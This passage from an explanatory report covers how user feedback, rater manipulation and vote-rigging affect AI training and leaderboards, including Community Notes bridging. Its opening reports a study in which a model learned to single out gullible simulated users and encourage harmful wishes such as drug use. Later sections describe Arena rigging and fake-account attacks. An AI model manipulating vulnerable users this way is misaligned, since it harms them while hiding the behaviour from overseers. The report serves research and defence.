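A small group can also influence a model without affecting the average much. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, some of these users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful wishes, such as wanting to take drugs. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from background details and encouraged their harmful wishes, while still giving the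 others sound advice.

The simulation probably made these users easier to recognize than they would be in real life, because the researchers gave them background descriptions implying that they were gullible or over-dependent. Still, it shows that a minority doesn't have to win an overall vote if the model can tell who belongs to it. These simulated users weren't trying to corrupt the model. The section "False and duplicated votes in open rating systems" covers people who are.

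### Why complaints tell more than praise

Developers still have good reason to listen to users. People who use a model for their own work see failures that no tester thought to look for, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Users also give feedback in words, by correcting the model or rephrasing a request. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled such feedback by hand in 109 real conversations. In WildChat, a public log of everyday chatbot use, it appeared in 30 of the 34 users' second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Negative feedback was frequent and praise was rare, but they define negative feedback broadly, including requests for missing detail.

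Praise was also less trustworthy. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, and the researchers found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Refusals made up less than 3% of praised replies, of criticized replies and of replies that drew neither, so they explained little of the criticism.

The researchers found it difficult to use complaints to improve models. They had a stronger model rewrite the criticized answers, using either the user's complaint or only the original question, and trained two smaller models on the results. Using the complaints gave higher scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but lower scores in all four on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions. They concluded that user feedback is a noisy signal for training.

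Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the AI models that judge such experiments are partly at fault. They asked models to revise answers that real users had criticized. A large model fixed 89% of the problems when given the user's complaint and 70% without it, while a small model fixed 53% and 26%. In cases where only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one, apparently because the judge favored improvements in style.

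These figures depend on another AI model's judgments of whether the problem was fixed, and on the real conversations those judgments agreed only weakly with human checks. They agreed much more closely in a second test, in which the researchers planted errors in good answers. In that test, the large model fixed 96% of the errors with feedback and 86% without. Both tests involved revising an answer on the spot, so they don't show that training on complaints produces a better model.

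The planted errors also show how much a comment adds to a click. The small model fixed 49% of a sample of these errors without help and 60% when told only that something was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys. It fixed 66% when the feedback identified the problem and 81% when the feedback explained how to fix it. A pharmacist who writes that the dose is twice the safe maximum therefore gives a developer far more useful information than one who clicks thumbs-down, because someone can check the claim.

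Written feedback can also help separate tastes from errors. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the complaint is valid for that user but shouldn't change the answer for everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real complaints on this basis, and it classified 47.9% as applying to all users who might ask the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications. About half of the complaints would thus be misleading as general lessons, even though they were sincere.

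### How developers describe their practice in 2026

Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback is still central to the training that follows a model's initial stage, though developers now often add synthetic data based on written principles. The most detailed recent account of how a company uses clicks is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted to increase engagement, so it had good reason to trust users' reactions, but it made the preferences of trained annotators the main reward and gave users' signals a supporting role.

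They found four biases that made models of users' reactions unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so the signal favored long answers over questions.
- Many thumbs-ups came at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognizing the type of conversation.
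- Reward models gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest reply.

The team therefore used only two user signals, thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation, to help select training examples. It also limited each AI character to 3% of the selected conversations, which keeps fans of a few popular characters from supplying most of the data.

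A reward model trained on users' conversations scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Version 12 failed in the A/B test, where the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that it had optimized too hard for one imperfect reward model, and it now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

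Meta still judges whether a new version is an improvement by how randomly chosen users behave in week-long A/B tests. These tests include people who never click a reaction button, which removes one source of self-selection. But they measure how much people use the chatbot, which a wrong answer may not reduce if nobody notices it.

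## False and duplicated votes in open rating systems

So far, we have assumed that raters give their real opinions. Manipulation means submitting false judgments, or more votes than the rules are meant to allow, to get a preferred result. One rater can misreport, many raters can coordinate, or one person can vote through many accounts, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack.

In the dose example, A leads by 65 votes to 35, so no single rater can change the winner. If 16 of A's supporters agree to switch, B wins by 51 to 49. One person could also make B win, without persuading anyone, by voting from 31 fake accounts. The votes would look the same whether a pharmacist opened the accounts to correct the dose or a seller of quack remedies opened them to promote a remedy.

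Identity checks can stop fake accounts, but they can't stop real people from giving false ratings. A strategyproof rule for combining ratings removes the reason to lie, because misreporting never helps a rater, whatever the other raters do.

### Why honest voting is hard to guarantee

Majority voting is strategyproof when there are only two answers, but adding a third can give raters a reason to lie.

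In the earlier Borda count with A, B and a clumsy copy of B, B won by 135 points to A's 130. A's 65 supporters truthfully ranked B second and the copy last. If six of them lie only about the order of the two answers they didn't want, ranking the copy above B, then B falls to 129 points and A, which has the wrong dose, wins.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that this problem is general. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner from the raters' rankings without using chance, when raters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win. The only strategyproof rule of this kind is a dictatorship, in which one fixed rater's favorite always wins. Roughly, if several raters have influence, someone's ranking of two options will sometimes affect whether a third wins, and that rater can then gain by lying about the comparison that matters less to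 them. The theorem guarantees only that such situations exist, but they may be rare, and a rater may need to know how everyone else will vote to exploit one.

Rules outside the theorem's conditions can remove the incentive to lie. Drawing one rater at random and following their vote is strategyproof, because a lie could only hurt the rater drawn. If the options lie on a line, such as answer lengths, and everyone prefers lengths closer to their own ideal, choosing the median of the reported ideals is also strategyproof. Payments can also reward honesty (see "Paying raters with peer prediction").

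The proportional method of Kim and colleagues, which relies on each answer's worst head-to-head result, limits what raters can gain by lying but doesn't eliminate it. Raters who lie can weaken a compromise they would otherwise support, but they can't push an answer's worst result below the share of honest raters who like it best.

### Simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, applies the Bradley–Terry formula to votes from the public. It ranks models instead of training them, but it shows what can happen when anyone may contribute to pooled comparisons. The stakes are high because the company sells AI developers evaluations based on its users' feedback. An October 2026 funding round valued it at $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

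Voters see the models' names only after voting, so an attacker must first work out which model wrote which answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 95% accuracy for most of the models they tested. They then simulated an attacker who votes only when the targeted model seems to be present.

| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
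|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker submits far more prompts than votes because the targeted model seldom appears. Models near the bottom were easier to move, partly because they had fewer genuine votes. The researchers estimated that attacking a system without defenses would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the tool that recognizes the model.

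In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues added false votes to a record of about 1.7 million real votes covering 129 models, and needed only hundreds to improve a model's rank. Their attacker also votes in comparisons that don't include the model being promoted. Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote between two rivals can change the promoted model's rank.

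The two estimates, "a thousand" and "hundreds", are further apart than they look, because Min and colleagues count every comparison the attacker takes part in. Their count corresponds to the prompts in the table, not the votes, and Huang and colleagues' attacker usually needed more than 10,000 prompts to gain a single place.

In an idealized test where the attacker knew every model's identity, 20,000 false votes raised models by about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker voted only on the chosen model. In a smaller but more realistic simulation, with 25 models and an imperfect identification tool, models rose an average of five places when the attacker had past voting records and three when the attacker had only the published scores. Releasing voting records lets outsiders audit a leaderboard but also helps attackers manipulate it.

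*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces these weaknesses to the Borda count. Using about 100,000 real votes on 55 models, the researchers raised some models by up to 20 places with false votes equal to at most 10% of the total, and by two or three places with less than 2%. They also raised models by up to 15 places by entering copies of other models, much as the clumsy copy helped B. A third method was to ask questions that suit the favored model. A strategyproof rule would not prevent this, because the votes may all be honest and the rule takes the questions and candidates as given. Combining the methods moved models by up to 45 places.

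*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) describes a way to change the rank of chosen models with fewer actions than Min and colleagues needed. Close rankings can also change without an attacker. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the order at the top.

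All of these results come from simulations on past votes. When Huang and colleagues published their study, Chatbot Arena's developers knew of no real attempts to rig the leaderboard.

### Defenses and honest dissenters

Huang and colleagues told the developers about the weakness in August 2024, and Min and colleagues contacted them that September. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and checks for malicious users. The developers began working with Huang's team to add logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots.

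These measures raise the price of rigging, though a rich attacker could still hire real people. Logins make each account cost something, and voting limits force an attacker to open more accounts. The researchers estimate that refusing to count repeated prompts would add about $2.20 for each new prompt, or about $99,000 for the 45,000 prompts needed to move a model from second place to first. A developer promoting its own model could pay much less, because it can recognize that model's answers more easily. Logins may also change how honest people vote, since those people are no longer anonymous.

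Detecting suspicious voting patterns is harder. Huang and colleagues tested a detector that assumes honest users have similar preferences and flags people who depart from them. It caught careless attackers but missed those who imitated ordinary voters. Adding random noise to the published ranking exposed the imitators but made the ranking less accurate. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that went against a model's expected win rate. Even the strictest setting, which discarded votes against any model with more than a 70% chance of winning, only reduced the gain from their attacks from about ten places to six or seven.

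Both defenses treat unusual votes as suspect, so they can discount the votes of experts who are in the minority. Suppose a developer applied the 70% filter to individual answers, and 75 of 100 raters chose the wrong dose. The filter would discard all 25 votes for the correct one. A pharmacist who regularly votes against popular but careless answers could also look like an attacker. Platforms that require agreement between opposed groups face different attacks (see "How agreement between groups can be faked or blocked").

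Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, keep suspicious votes in the data and report how many corrupt votes each claim could withstand. If one model beats another by 600 votes to 400, it takes 200 forged votes from fake accounts to produce a tie, but only 100 votes altered by colluding annotators, because altering a vote moves it from one side to the other. The certified number is somewhat lower, since some of the lead may be due to chance. In about 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, the order of clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes. But when the researchers assessed all pairs together, they couldn't certify that GPT-4o was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even assuming nobody had forged any votes. Readers still have to judge how many votes someone might have forged.

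Arena discloses little on its public pages about its current defenses against false and duplicated votes. In *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy dated April 30, it promises to collect at least 1,000 votes before listing a model and says that, to protect "leaderboard integrity", it adjusts how often models appear. It publishes its ranking software and part of its data so that outsiders can check the results. Its *FAQ* invites people to vote as often as they like, but Arena counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous. Neither page mentions logins, voting limits or fraud detection, though the site may use them.

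### When raters lie to the training process

Raters in preference training face the same temptation. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who care about what the final model does and may pick answers they don't prefer in order to influence it. Like Wojtowicz and colleagues, they assume that how much a rater likes an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, such as friendliness or detail. The training method estimates each rater's weights from their choices.

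Raters can provably manipulate existing methods, including the maximin training of Chakraborty and colleagues. In one example, rater 1 cares about only one feature, say friendliness, while rater 2 cares equally about friendliness and detail. The model must choose between a balanced answer and a friendlier one with no detail.

| | Rater 1's true benefit | Rater 1's benefit after lying, as estimated | Rater 2's benefit |
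|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Friendlier answer | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

If both raters are honest, maximin chooses the balanced answer, because its lower score is 0.50 and the friendlier answer's is 0.375. If rater 1 pretends to dislike detail, the balanced answer appears to give them no benefit, so maximin chooses the friendlier one. Rater 1's true benefit then rises from 0.50 to 0.75, while rater 2's falls to 0.375. Any rule that protects whoever seems worst off gives people a reason to understate how much they benefit.

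One dishonest rater can do much more damage to a method that adds up everyone's estimated benefits. Suppose ten raters each gain 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while an eleventh gains 0.01 from B and nothing from A. B also contains bullet points, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh rater pretends to like bullet points so much that B seems worth 10.1 to them, B wins by 10.1 to 10, and the raters' true total benefit falls from 10 to 0.01. Raters don't state these numbers directly, but under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater who always chooses answers with bullet points appears to care about them intensely. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

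Requiring strategyproofness can also greatly reduce the total benefit to raters. The researchers show that a strategyproof training method would also give a strategyproof voting rule, with each possible answer as a candidate. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to rules that use chance then imply that the method must follow one rater, choose between two fixed answers, or pick at random among such rules. If 100 raters have different favorites but share a second choice they like almost as much, that second choice would please everyone. Following one rater, even one drawn at random, would please that person and give the other 99 almost nothing. In general, with k raters, a strategyproof method can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best achievable total benefit.

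These theorems describe the worst possible cases. They don't show how often raters lie or how much damage they do in practice, whereas the leaderboard simulations measure the effect of particular attacks on real voting records. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found in laboratory training experiments that one user's feedback could change the factual claims a small model generates.

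Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by assuming that the model can vary each feature of its behavior independently. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately and measures the uncertainty in those estimates. It takes the median weight for each feature and trains the model to do as well as possible under the least favorable estimates that the data allow.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration. If five raters give friendliness weights of −1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the median is 2. If the last rater claims 400 instead of 4, the average rises from 1.8 to 81, but the median is still 2. The method would be exactly strategyproof if the reported weights were known perfectly, but with limited data it is only approximately so, because estimation errors can create small opportunities to gain by lying.

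Let d be the number of features, n the number of comparisons per rater and k the number of raters. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the model's possible behavior, the bounds are

- gain from lying: √(d/n)
- loss of average benefit: √(d/k) + k√(d/n).

Collecting four times as many comparisons from each rater halves the bound on what a rater can gain by lying. The term √(d/k), where k is the number of raters, is the loss from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as more raters join. But the other term grows with k, so doubling the number of raters requires four times as many comparisons from each person to keep that term constant. The method also requires a record of which rater made each comparison, so it can't use anonymous clicks.

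The method would not help the pharmacists either. If 65 of 100 raters can't tell a right dose from a wrong one, their choices put no weight on correctness, so the median weight is zero however consistently the pharmacists vote. The method limits what a rater can gain by lying, but it doesn't stop one person from posing as many raters. Thirty-one fake accounts could therefore raise the median above zero, just as they could overturn the original vote.

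## How bridging-based ranking finds agreement between opposed groups

Bridging-based ranking places items higher when both sides of a disagreement support them. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes perhaps the simplest version, which ranks each item by its lowest approval rate across groups. In the dose example, A would still win because its lowest rate is 37.5% (in group 2), while B's is 17% (in group 1).

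That version works only if someone has already sorted the raters into groups. Community Notes, the fact-checking program on the social network X, instead infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings. Meta, TikTok and Google have since started similar programs. Most of the evidence on bridging therefore concerns short corrections to social media posts and may not carry over to AI answers (see "Bridging applied to AI answers").

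### Why a simple count was not enough

Volunteers called contributors write notes, usually a sentence or two with a link to a source, on posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to everyone if enough contributors from different points of view rate it helpful.

New contributors start as raters and earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual results. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 1% of the 405,000 people allowed to write notes had produced 31% of them. According to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, AI accounts have also written notes since late 2025. Human contributors rate these notes in the same way as the others. Contributors choose which notes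 to rate, just as chatbot users choose which responses to give a thumbs-up.

Twitter, as X was then called, launched the program in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team behind the program, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues explain that they couldn't simply add up the votes, because the program's data and code are public and an organized group could easily have worked out how many votes it needed. The team spent a long time on variants of PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, before finding that bridging did best in their tests.

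Contributors also tended to favor notes by people on their own side, so when ratings were simply counted, a note could pass if enough people from one side rated it. Twitter replaced the 84% rule with bridging on February 28, 2022.

### How the model separates viewpoint from support

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the algorithm. It counts "not helpful" as 0, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "helpful" as 1, and predicts each rating as

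predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's cross-group score + (rater's viewpoint score × note's viewpoint score).

Leniency is a rater's general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The product at the end is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of the main disagreement, and negative when they are on opposite sides. The cross-group score is the support that remains after the model accounts for the other terms, and X uses it to decide whether to display the note.

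Suppose the overall mean rating is 0.4, and a note has a cross-group score of 0.2 and a viewpoint score of −0.3. For raters of average leniency, the model predicts a rating of 0.9 from someone with a viewpoint score of −1, 0.3 from someone at +1, and 0.6 from someone at zero. The prediction at zero is above the mean by 0.2, the note's cross-group score.

Nobody tells the model what anyone's viewpoint is. It adjusts all the scores together to make the following total as small as possible:

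sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)²
+ 0.15 × (squares of the overall mean, leniencies and cross-group scores)
+ 0.03 × (squares of the viewpoint scores).

The first line measures how badly the predictions fit. The other two are regularization, a penalty that keeps scores near zero unless the ratings justify larger ones. The penalty is five times as heavy on cross-group scores as on viewpoint scores, so the model explains support by viewpoint wherever it can.

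For example, suppose everyone who rates a note has a viewpoint score of +1, and their ratings are 0.6 higher than the mean and their leniency would predict. The note may be good, or it may just appeal to that side. Raising either its cross-group score or its viewpoint score would fit the ratings equally well, so the model uses the combination with the smallest penalty. That attributes five sixths of the extra support to viewpoint, leaving a cross-group score of at most 0.1. More praise from the same side can't raise the score above that, but praise from the other side can. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about any narrow coalition, however large and unanimous. But the model estimates people's viewpoints only from their ratings, so an account can build up a false history of disagreement (see "How agreement between groups can be faked or blocked").

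Each viewpoint is a single number, so the model can represent only one axis of disagreement. Wojcik and colleagues used one number to avoid overfitting a small dataset, and adding a second reduced the error on unseen ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. They expected to add more dimensions as the program grew, but the production system still uses one. The axis is largely political, though nobody designed it to be. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reconstructed the scores, 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress were on one side of zero and 95% of notes on posts by Democrats were on the other. The axis also matched the main political divide in all 13 countries they examined.

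The original algorithm turned the scores into decisions in four steps:

1. It dropped raters with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five.
2. It fitted the model and gave each note a provisional label: "helpful" for a cross-group score of at least 0.40, "not helpful" for −0.08 or lower, and "needs more ratings" for anything in between.
3. It removed raters whose early ratings matched fewer than 66% of the provisional labels, along with people who had written too many poor notes.
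4. It fitted the model again without them and applied the same thresholds.

The third step removed about half of the raters. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) observes that the model gives the remaining raters equal influence after accounting for ideology (see "Weighting raters by their track record"). X has since added separate models for topics and for groups of users, and it no longer displays notes with a viewpoint score above 0.5 or below −0.5.

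### The dose example with two viewpoints

We can apply the idea to the wrong-dose example by placing everyone in group 1 at −1 and everyone in group 2 at +1. A line through an answer's support in the two groups then gives, at 0, the model's predicted support from someone exactly in the middle.

| | Support in group 1 | Support in group 2 | Pooled support | Support at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
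| A | 83% | 37.5% | 65% | 0.60 |
| B | 17% | 62.5% | 35% | 0.40 |
| A, with group 1 ten times as large | 83% | 37.5% | 80% | 0.60 |
| B, with group 1 ten times as large | 17% | 62.5% | 20% | 0.40 |

If group 1 grows from 60 people to 600 and votes in the same proportions, A's pooled support rises from 65% to 80%. Its support at the midpoint stays at 0.60, because the line depends on each group's rate of support, not its size. An enthusiastic majority therefore can't raise A's midpoint support by recruiting more people who vote the way it does.

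This example is much simpler than the deployed algorithm because it leaves out leniency and the penalties. It also uses a different scale, so B's 0.40 isn't comparable to the display threshold of 0.40. The midpoint figures include the overall mean, which the cross-group score leaves out. If the mean were 0.5, A would have a cross-group score of about +0.10 and B about −0.10, and X would display neither.

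The example also fixes the zero point halfway between the groups, but the real algorithm has to find it. Moving every rater the same distance along the axis changes no predictions if the notes' cross-group scores change to compensate, so the ratings alone don't determine where zero is. The penalties can pull it towards a very large group, because that makes most raters' viewpoint scores smaller. If zero moved to the average rater, A would score 80%, as in a simple count. Group size may therefore matter more in practice than it does in the table.

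Even in the simplified version, the correct answer, B, loses to A. Bridging cuts A's lead from 30 percentage points to 21 and prevents group 1 from widening it by growing. The pharmacists in both groups chose B, but the algorithm averages their votes with those of the other members of their groups, most of whom can't recognize the error in A.

Bridging does make it easier for B to win. Under majority voting, 16 of A's supporters would have to switch. With bridging, 13 would be enough if all came from group 1, or nine if all came from group 2, where each vote changes the group's rate more. If only the pharmacists had rated these answers, B would have had 100% support in both groups. Bridging can therefore favor expertise when most of the people who choose to rate an item understand it.

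### The Birdwatch experiments

Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm by surveying Twitter users who weren't contributors, 7,387 in December 2021 and 15,935 in April 2022. Some saw a potentially misleading tweet on its own, and others saw the same tweet with a note. Both groups said whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. A third group rated how helpful the notes were.

The December survey compared ways of choosing notes. People who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%, no more than the average for all the notes tested. Notes chosen by bridging also seemed more helpful than the alternatives, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

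But the team also used this survey to decide which algorithm to adopt. The notes came from the top choices of eight algorithms, and the winner's lead in such a comparison is often partly luck. In the April survey, notes chosen by the winning algorithm reduced agreement by 26%. That survey used different tweets, and its threshold for including a note was lower than the threshold for displaying one, so the two surveys' figures aren't directly comparable. The April survey also didn't include the 84% rule, so the best evidence that bridging beats a supermajority comes from the same survey the team used to choose the bridging algorithm.

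In April, 64% of people found the notes helpful, including nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans. Twitter then ran an A/B test, in which users who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts with notes than users who didn't. That is good evidence that notes affect what people share, but the test didn't compare bridging with any other way of choosing notes.

The new rule may also have changed how contributors rate. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. Contributors became less clearly divided into two opposing camps, even though the share of negative relationships between them rose from 32% to 39%. A banner had told them that majorities no longer decided the outcome, which gave them a reason to look beyond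 their own side. The number of raters also doubled, but viewpoints became less polarized even among people who rated both before and after the switch. Without a control group, the study can't establish that bridging was the cause.

Bertani and colleagues also asked outside evaluators to judge 80 notes from each period, drawn at random whether or not the algorithm had selected them. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Because the notes were drawn this way, the comparison mainly reflects how well people were writing.

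### The price in unpublished notes and delay

Most notes never appear. According to Selvam and colleagues, contributors had given 126.9 million ratings to 1.85 million notes by January 2025. Nearly 60% of the ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9% of the notes had reached helpful status. Another 4.0% were "not helpful", and the remaining 88.1% were labeled "needs more ratings", which also covers notes with many ratings but no agreement.

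Some of these notes argue that a post needs no correction, so X never intended to display them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti excluded those notes and any with fewer than five ratings, and found that 12% of the rest reached helpful status. Baxter also points out that many proposed notes are inaccurate or badly written, and leaving them out makes the program more popular.

Notes that do appear may not last. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) followed 437,396 notes written up to July 2024. X displayed 10% of them, and 30% of those later disappeared when their status changed.

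Reaching agreement also takes time. In early 2025, half of successful notes reached helpful status within 4 hours and 47 minutes of submission, or 15 hours and 17 minutes after the original post. Bertani and colleagues cite an estimate that half of a post's reposts come within about six hours, so many people see a misleading post before its correction. The team replies that viral posts, which are the most likely to get notes, circulate for up to a day, and that professional fact-checks often take several days. X also notifies people who engaged with a post before its note appeared.

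The shortage of ratings has probably worsened. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), contributors submitted 59% more notes in the first half of 2026 than in the previous half-year, but the number of ratings per note fell by 35%, which implies that total ratings rose by only about 3%. AI accounts can write notes quickly, but each note still needs human raters with different viewpoints. The share of notes rated helpful was already falling before AI accounts joined, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) traces the decline to May 2024.

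Small communities are particularly short of raters. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that X published 7.8% of the Greek notes in the study, compared with 10.9% of all notes. Greek notes typically had about half as many ratings. When the researchers adjusted for this, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%, so the gap came mainly from a lack of raters.

A developer gathering training data could wait a few days for a verdict more easily than a social network can. But a method that reaches no verdict on most items would waste much of the rating work the developer paid for.

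### When agreement between opponents indicates quality

Baxter argues that bridging selects accurate notes because people who have often disagreed tend to call the same note helpful only when it is very accurate. This is plausible when errors are partisan. Suppose a false note appeals to 80% of the side it supports and 20% of the other, while an accurate note appeals to 70% of both. If the side the false note supports supplies 90% of the ratings, a simple count favors the false note by 74% to 70%. At the midpoint between the two sides, where each counts equally, the accurate note wins by 70% to 50%.

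Studies of published notes show that notes are usually sound when opponents agree on them. Baxter and colleagues cite one in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that found notes about COVID-19 vaccines highly accurate, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite research finding that selected notes largely agree with expert fact-checkers. These studies don't measure how many sound notes the algorithm leaves out.

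The argument also assumes that the two sides make different mistakes, much as Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters do. If 80% of both groups share a misconception, an answer that repeats it scores 0.80 at the midpoint and has a viewpoint score of zero. The algorithm cannot distinguish this from agreement on the truth. In the dose example, A scores only 0.60 because group 2 prefers B. If group 2 had liked A, the wrong dose, as much as group 1 did, A would have scored 0.83. Many medical misconceptions have no connection to politics, so a political opponent is no more likely than an ally to notice them. Wojcik and colleagues warn that notes are not guaranteed to meet a minimum standard of accuracy.

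The opposite failure occurs when a correction is true but divisive. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on June 2, 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated some candidates' totals a minute before it updated Pratt's, and he gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than the incumbent. County records disproved the rumor, and the federal prosecutor in Los Angeles called it false.

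In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) examined 60 notes on 29 of these posts, which had about 25 million views combined. Fifty-one of the notes correctly explained that the claim was false, but X displayed none of them. Nearly all had enough ratings but lacked consensus among raters. X also displayed none of the eight notes that defended the rumor, so bridging kept X from endorsing the falsehood but also from correcting it. DiResta concludes that a faction with a strong motive to believe a claim can veto a basic fact-check.

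Notes about elections in general fare worse than others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti calculated the share of notes that reached helpful status around four elections:

| Election | Notes about the election | All notes in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, 39% of notes about scams and impersonation succeeded. The researchers didn't check whether election notes were as accurate as the others, so lower accuracy could explain part of the gap. But they attribute the gap to the design, which displays only notes that both sides accept.

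Coleman, who leads the program, defends that design. He questions the point of showing a correct note that won't inform people, and argues that notes that seem biased could reduce trust in the whole system. The policy is reasonable for a service that offers context and lets readers judge, though a note that one party rejects could still help undecided readers. It is much less suitable for choosing a medical dose, where the answer has to be right whether or not both groups like it.

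Expertise creates another difficulty if it doesn't correspond to political divisions. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings and tested whether one axis was enough. In a separate test on more recent data, adding a second axis reduced the error on unseen ratings by 6%, and adding a third reduced it by 0.3%. They interpret the second axis as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest out on it.

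The researchers also estimated raters' positions without using any ratings of notes about COVID-19 or Ukraine. The positions still predicted how people would rate notes on those subjects, and the second dimension helped more than the first. This suggests a lasting difference in outlook between raters, though the researchers caution that the difference may not be the institutional trust they identified in the main analysis.

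Disagreement on the second axis strongly predicts which notes X leaves out. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those closest to the middle of the second axis but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. Fitting a second axis wouldn't get the notes furthest from the middle published under the current rule, because their cross-group scores would still be low, and some may be less helpful. But it would show that people at one end of the axis found them helpful, which can't be seen with a single axis. X would still have to decide how to use that information. Requiring agreement across both axes would exclude more notes, while accepting agreement across either would let more through.

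The dose example shows how much the choice of axis matters, although trusting institutions is not the same as having expertise. Suppose the algorithm placed the ten pharmacists at +1 and the other 90 raters at −1. B's support would be 100% among the pharmacists and 28% among the others, so it would score 0.64 at the midpoint and beat A, because the ten pharmacists would have as much influence as the other 90 raters.

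An algorithm that identifies the main disagreement across all ratings is unlikely to find this axis, because pharmacists differ from other people on only a small share of questions. It also cannot determine which end of an axis represents the better-informed raters.

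## How agreement between groups can be faked or blocked

A bridging algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, which can be faked. Someone who controls several accounts can make them appear to disagree for a while and then have them all support the same item. The algorithm counts that support as agreement between opponents.

Faking approval this way requires apparent support from both sides. Blocking approval is easier because the rule requires both sides to agree, so either side can block it alone.

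In the wrong-dose example, one person needed 31 fake accounts to make B, the correct answer, win a majority vote. Under the simplified bridging rule, which gives the two groups equal weight, 21 are enough if the algorithm places them all in group 1, because B's support there rises from 17% to 38%. If it places them all in group 2, where B is already popular, the person needs 51. Bridging therefore makes fake accounts less effective when they resemble an item's existing supporters, but it can make them more effective when they pose as its opponents. Someone promoting a wrong answer could exploit this just as easily.

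### How few ratings can fake agreement

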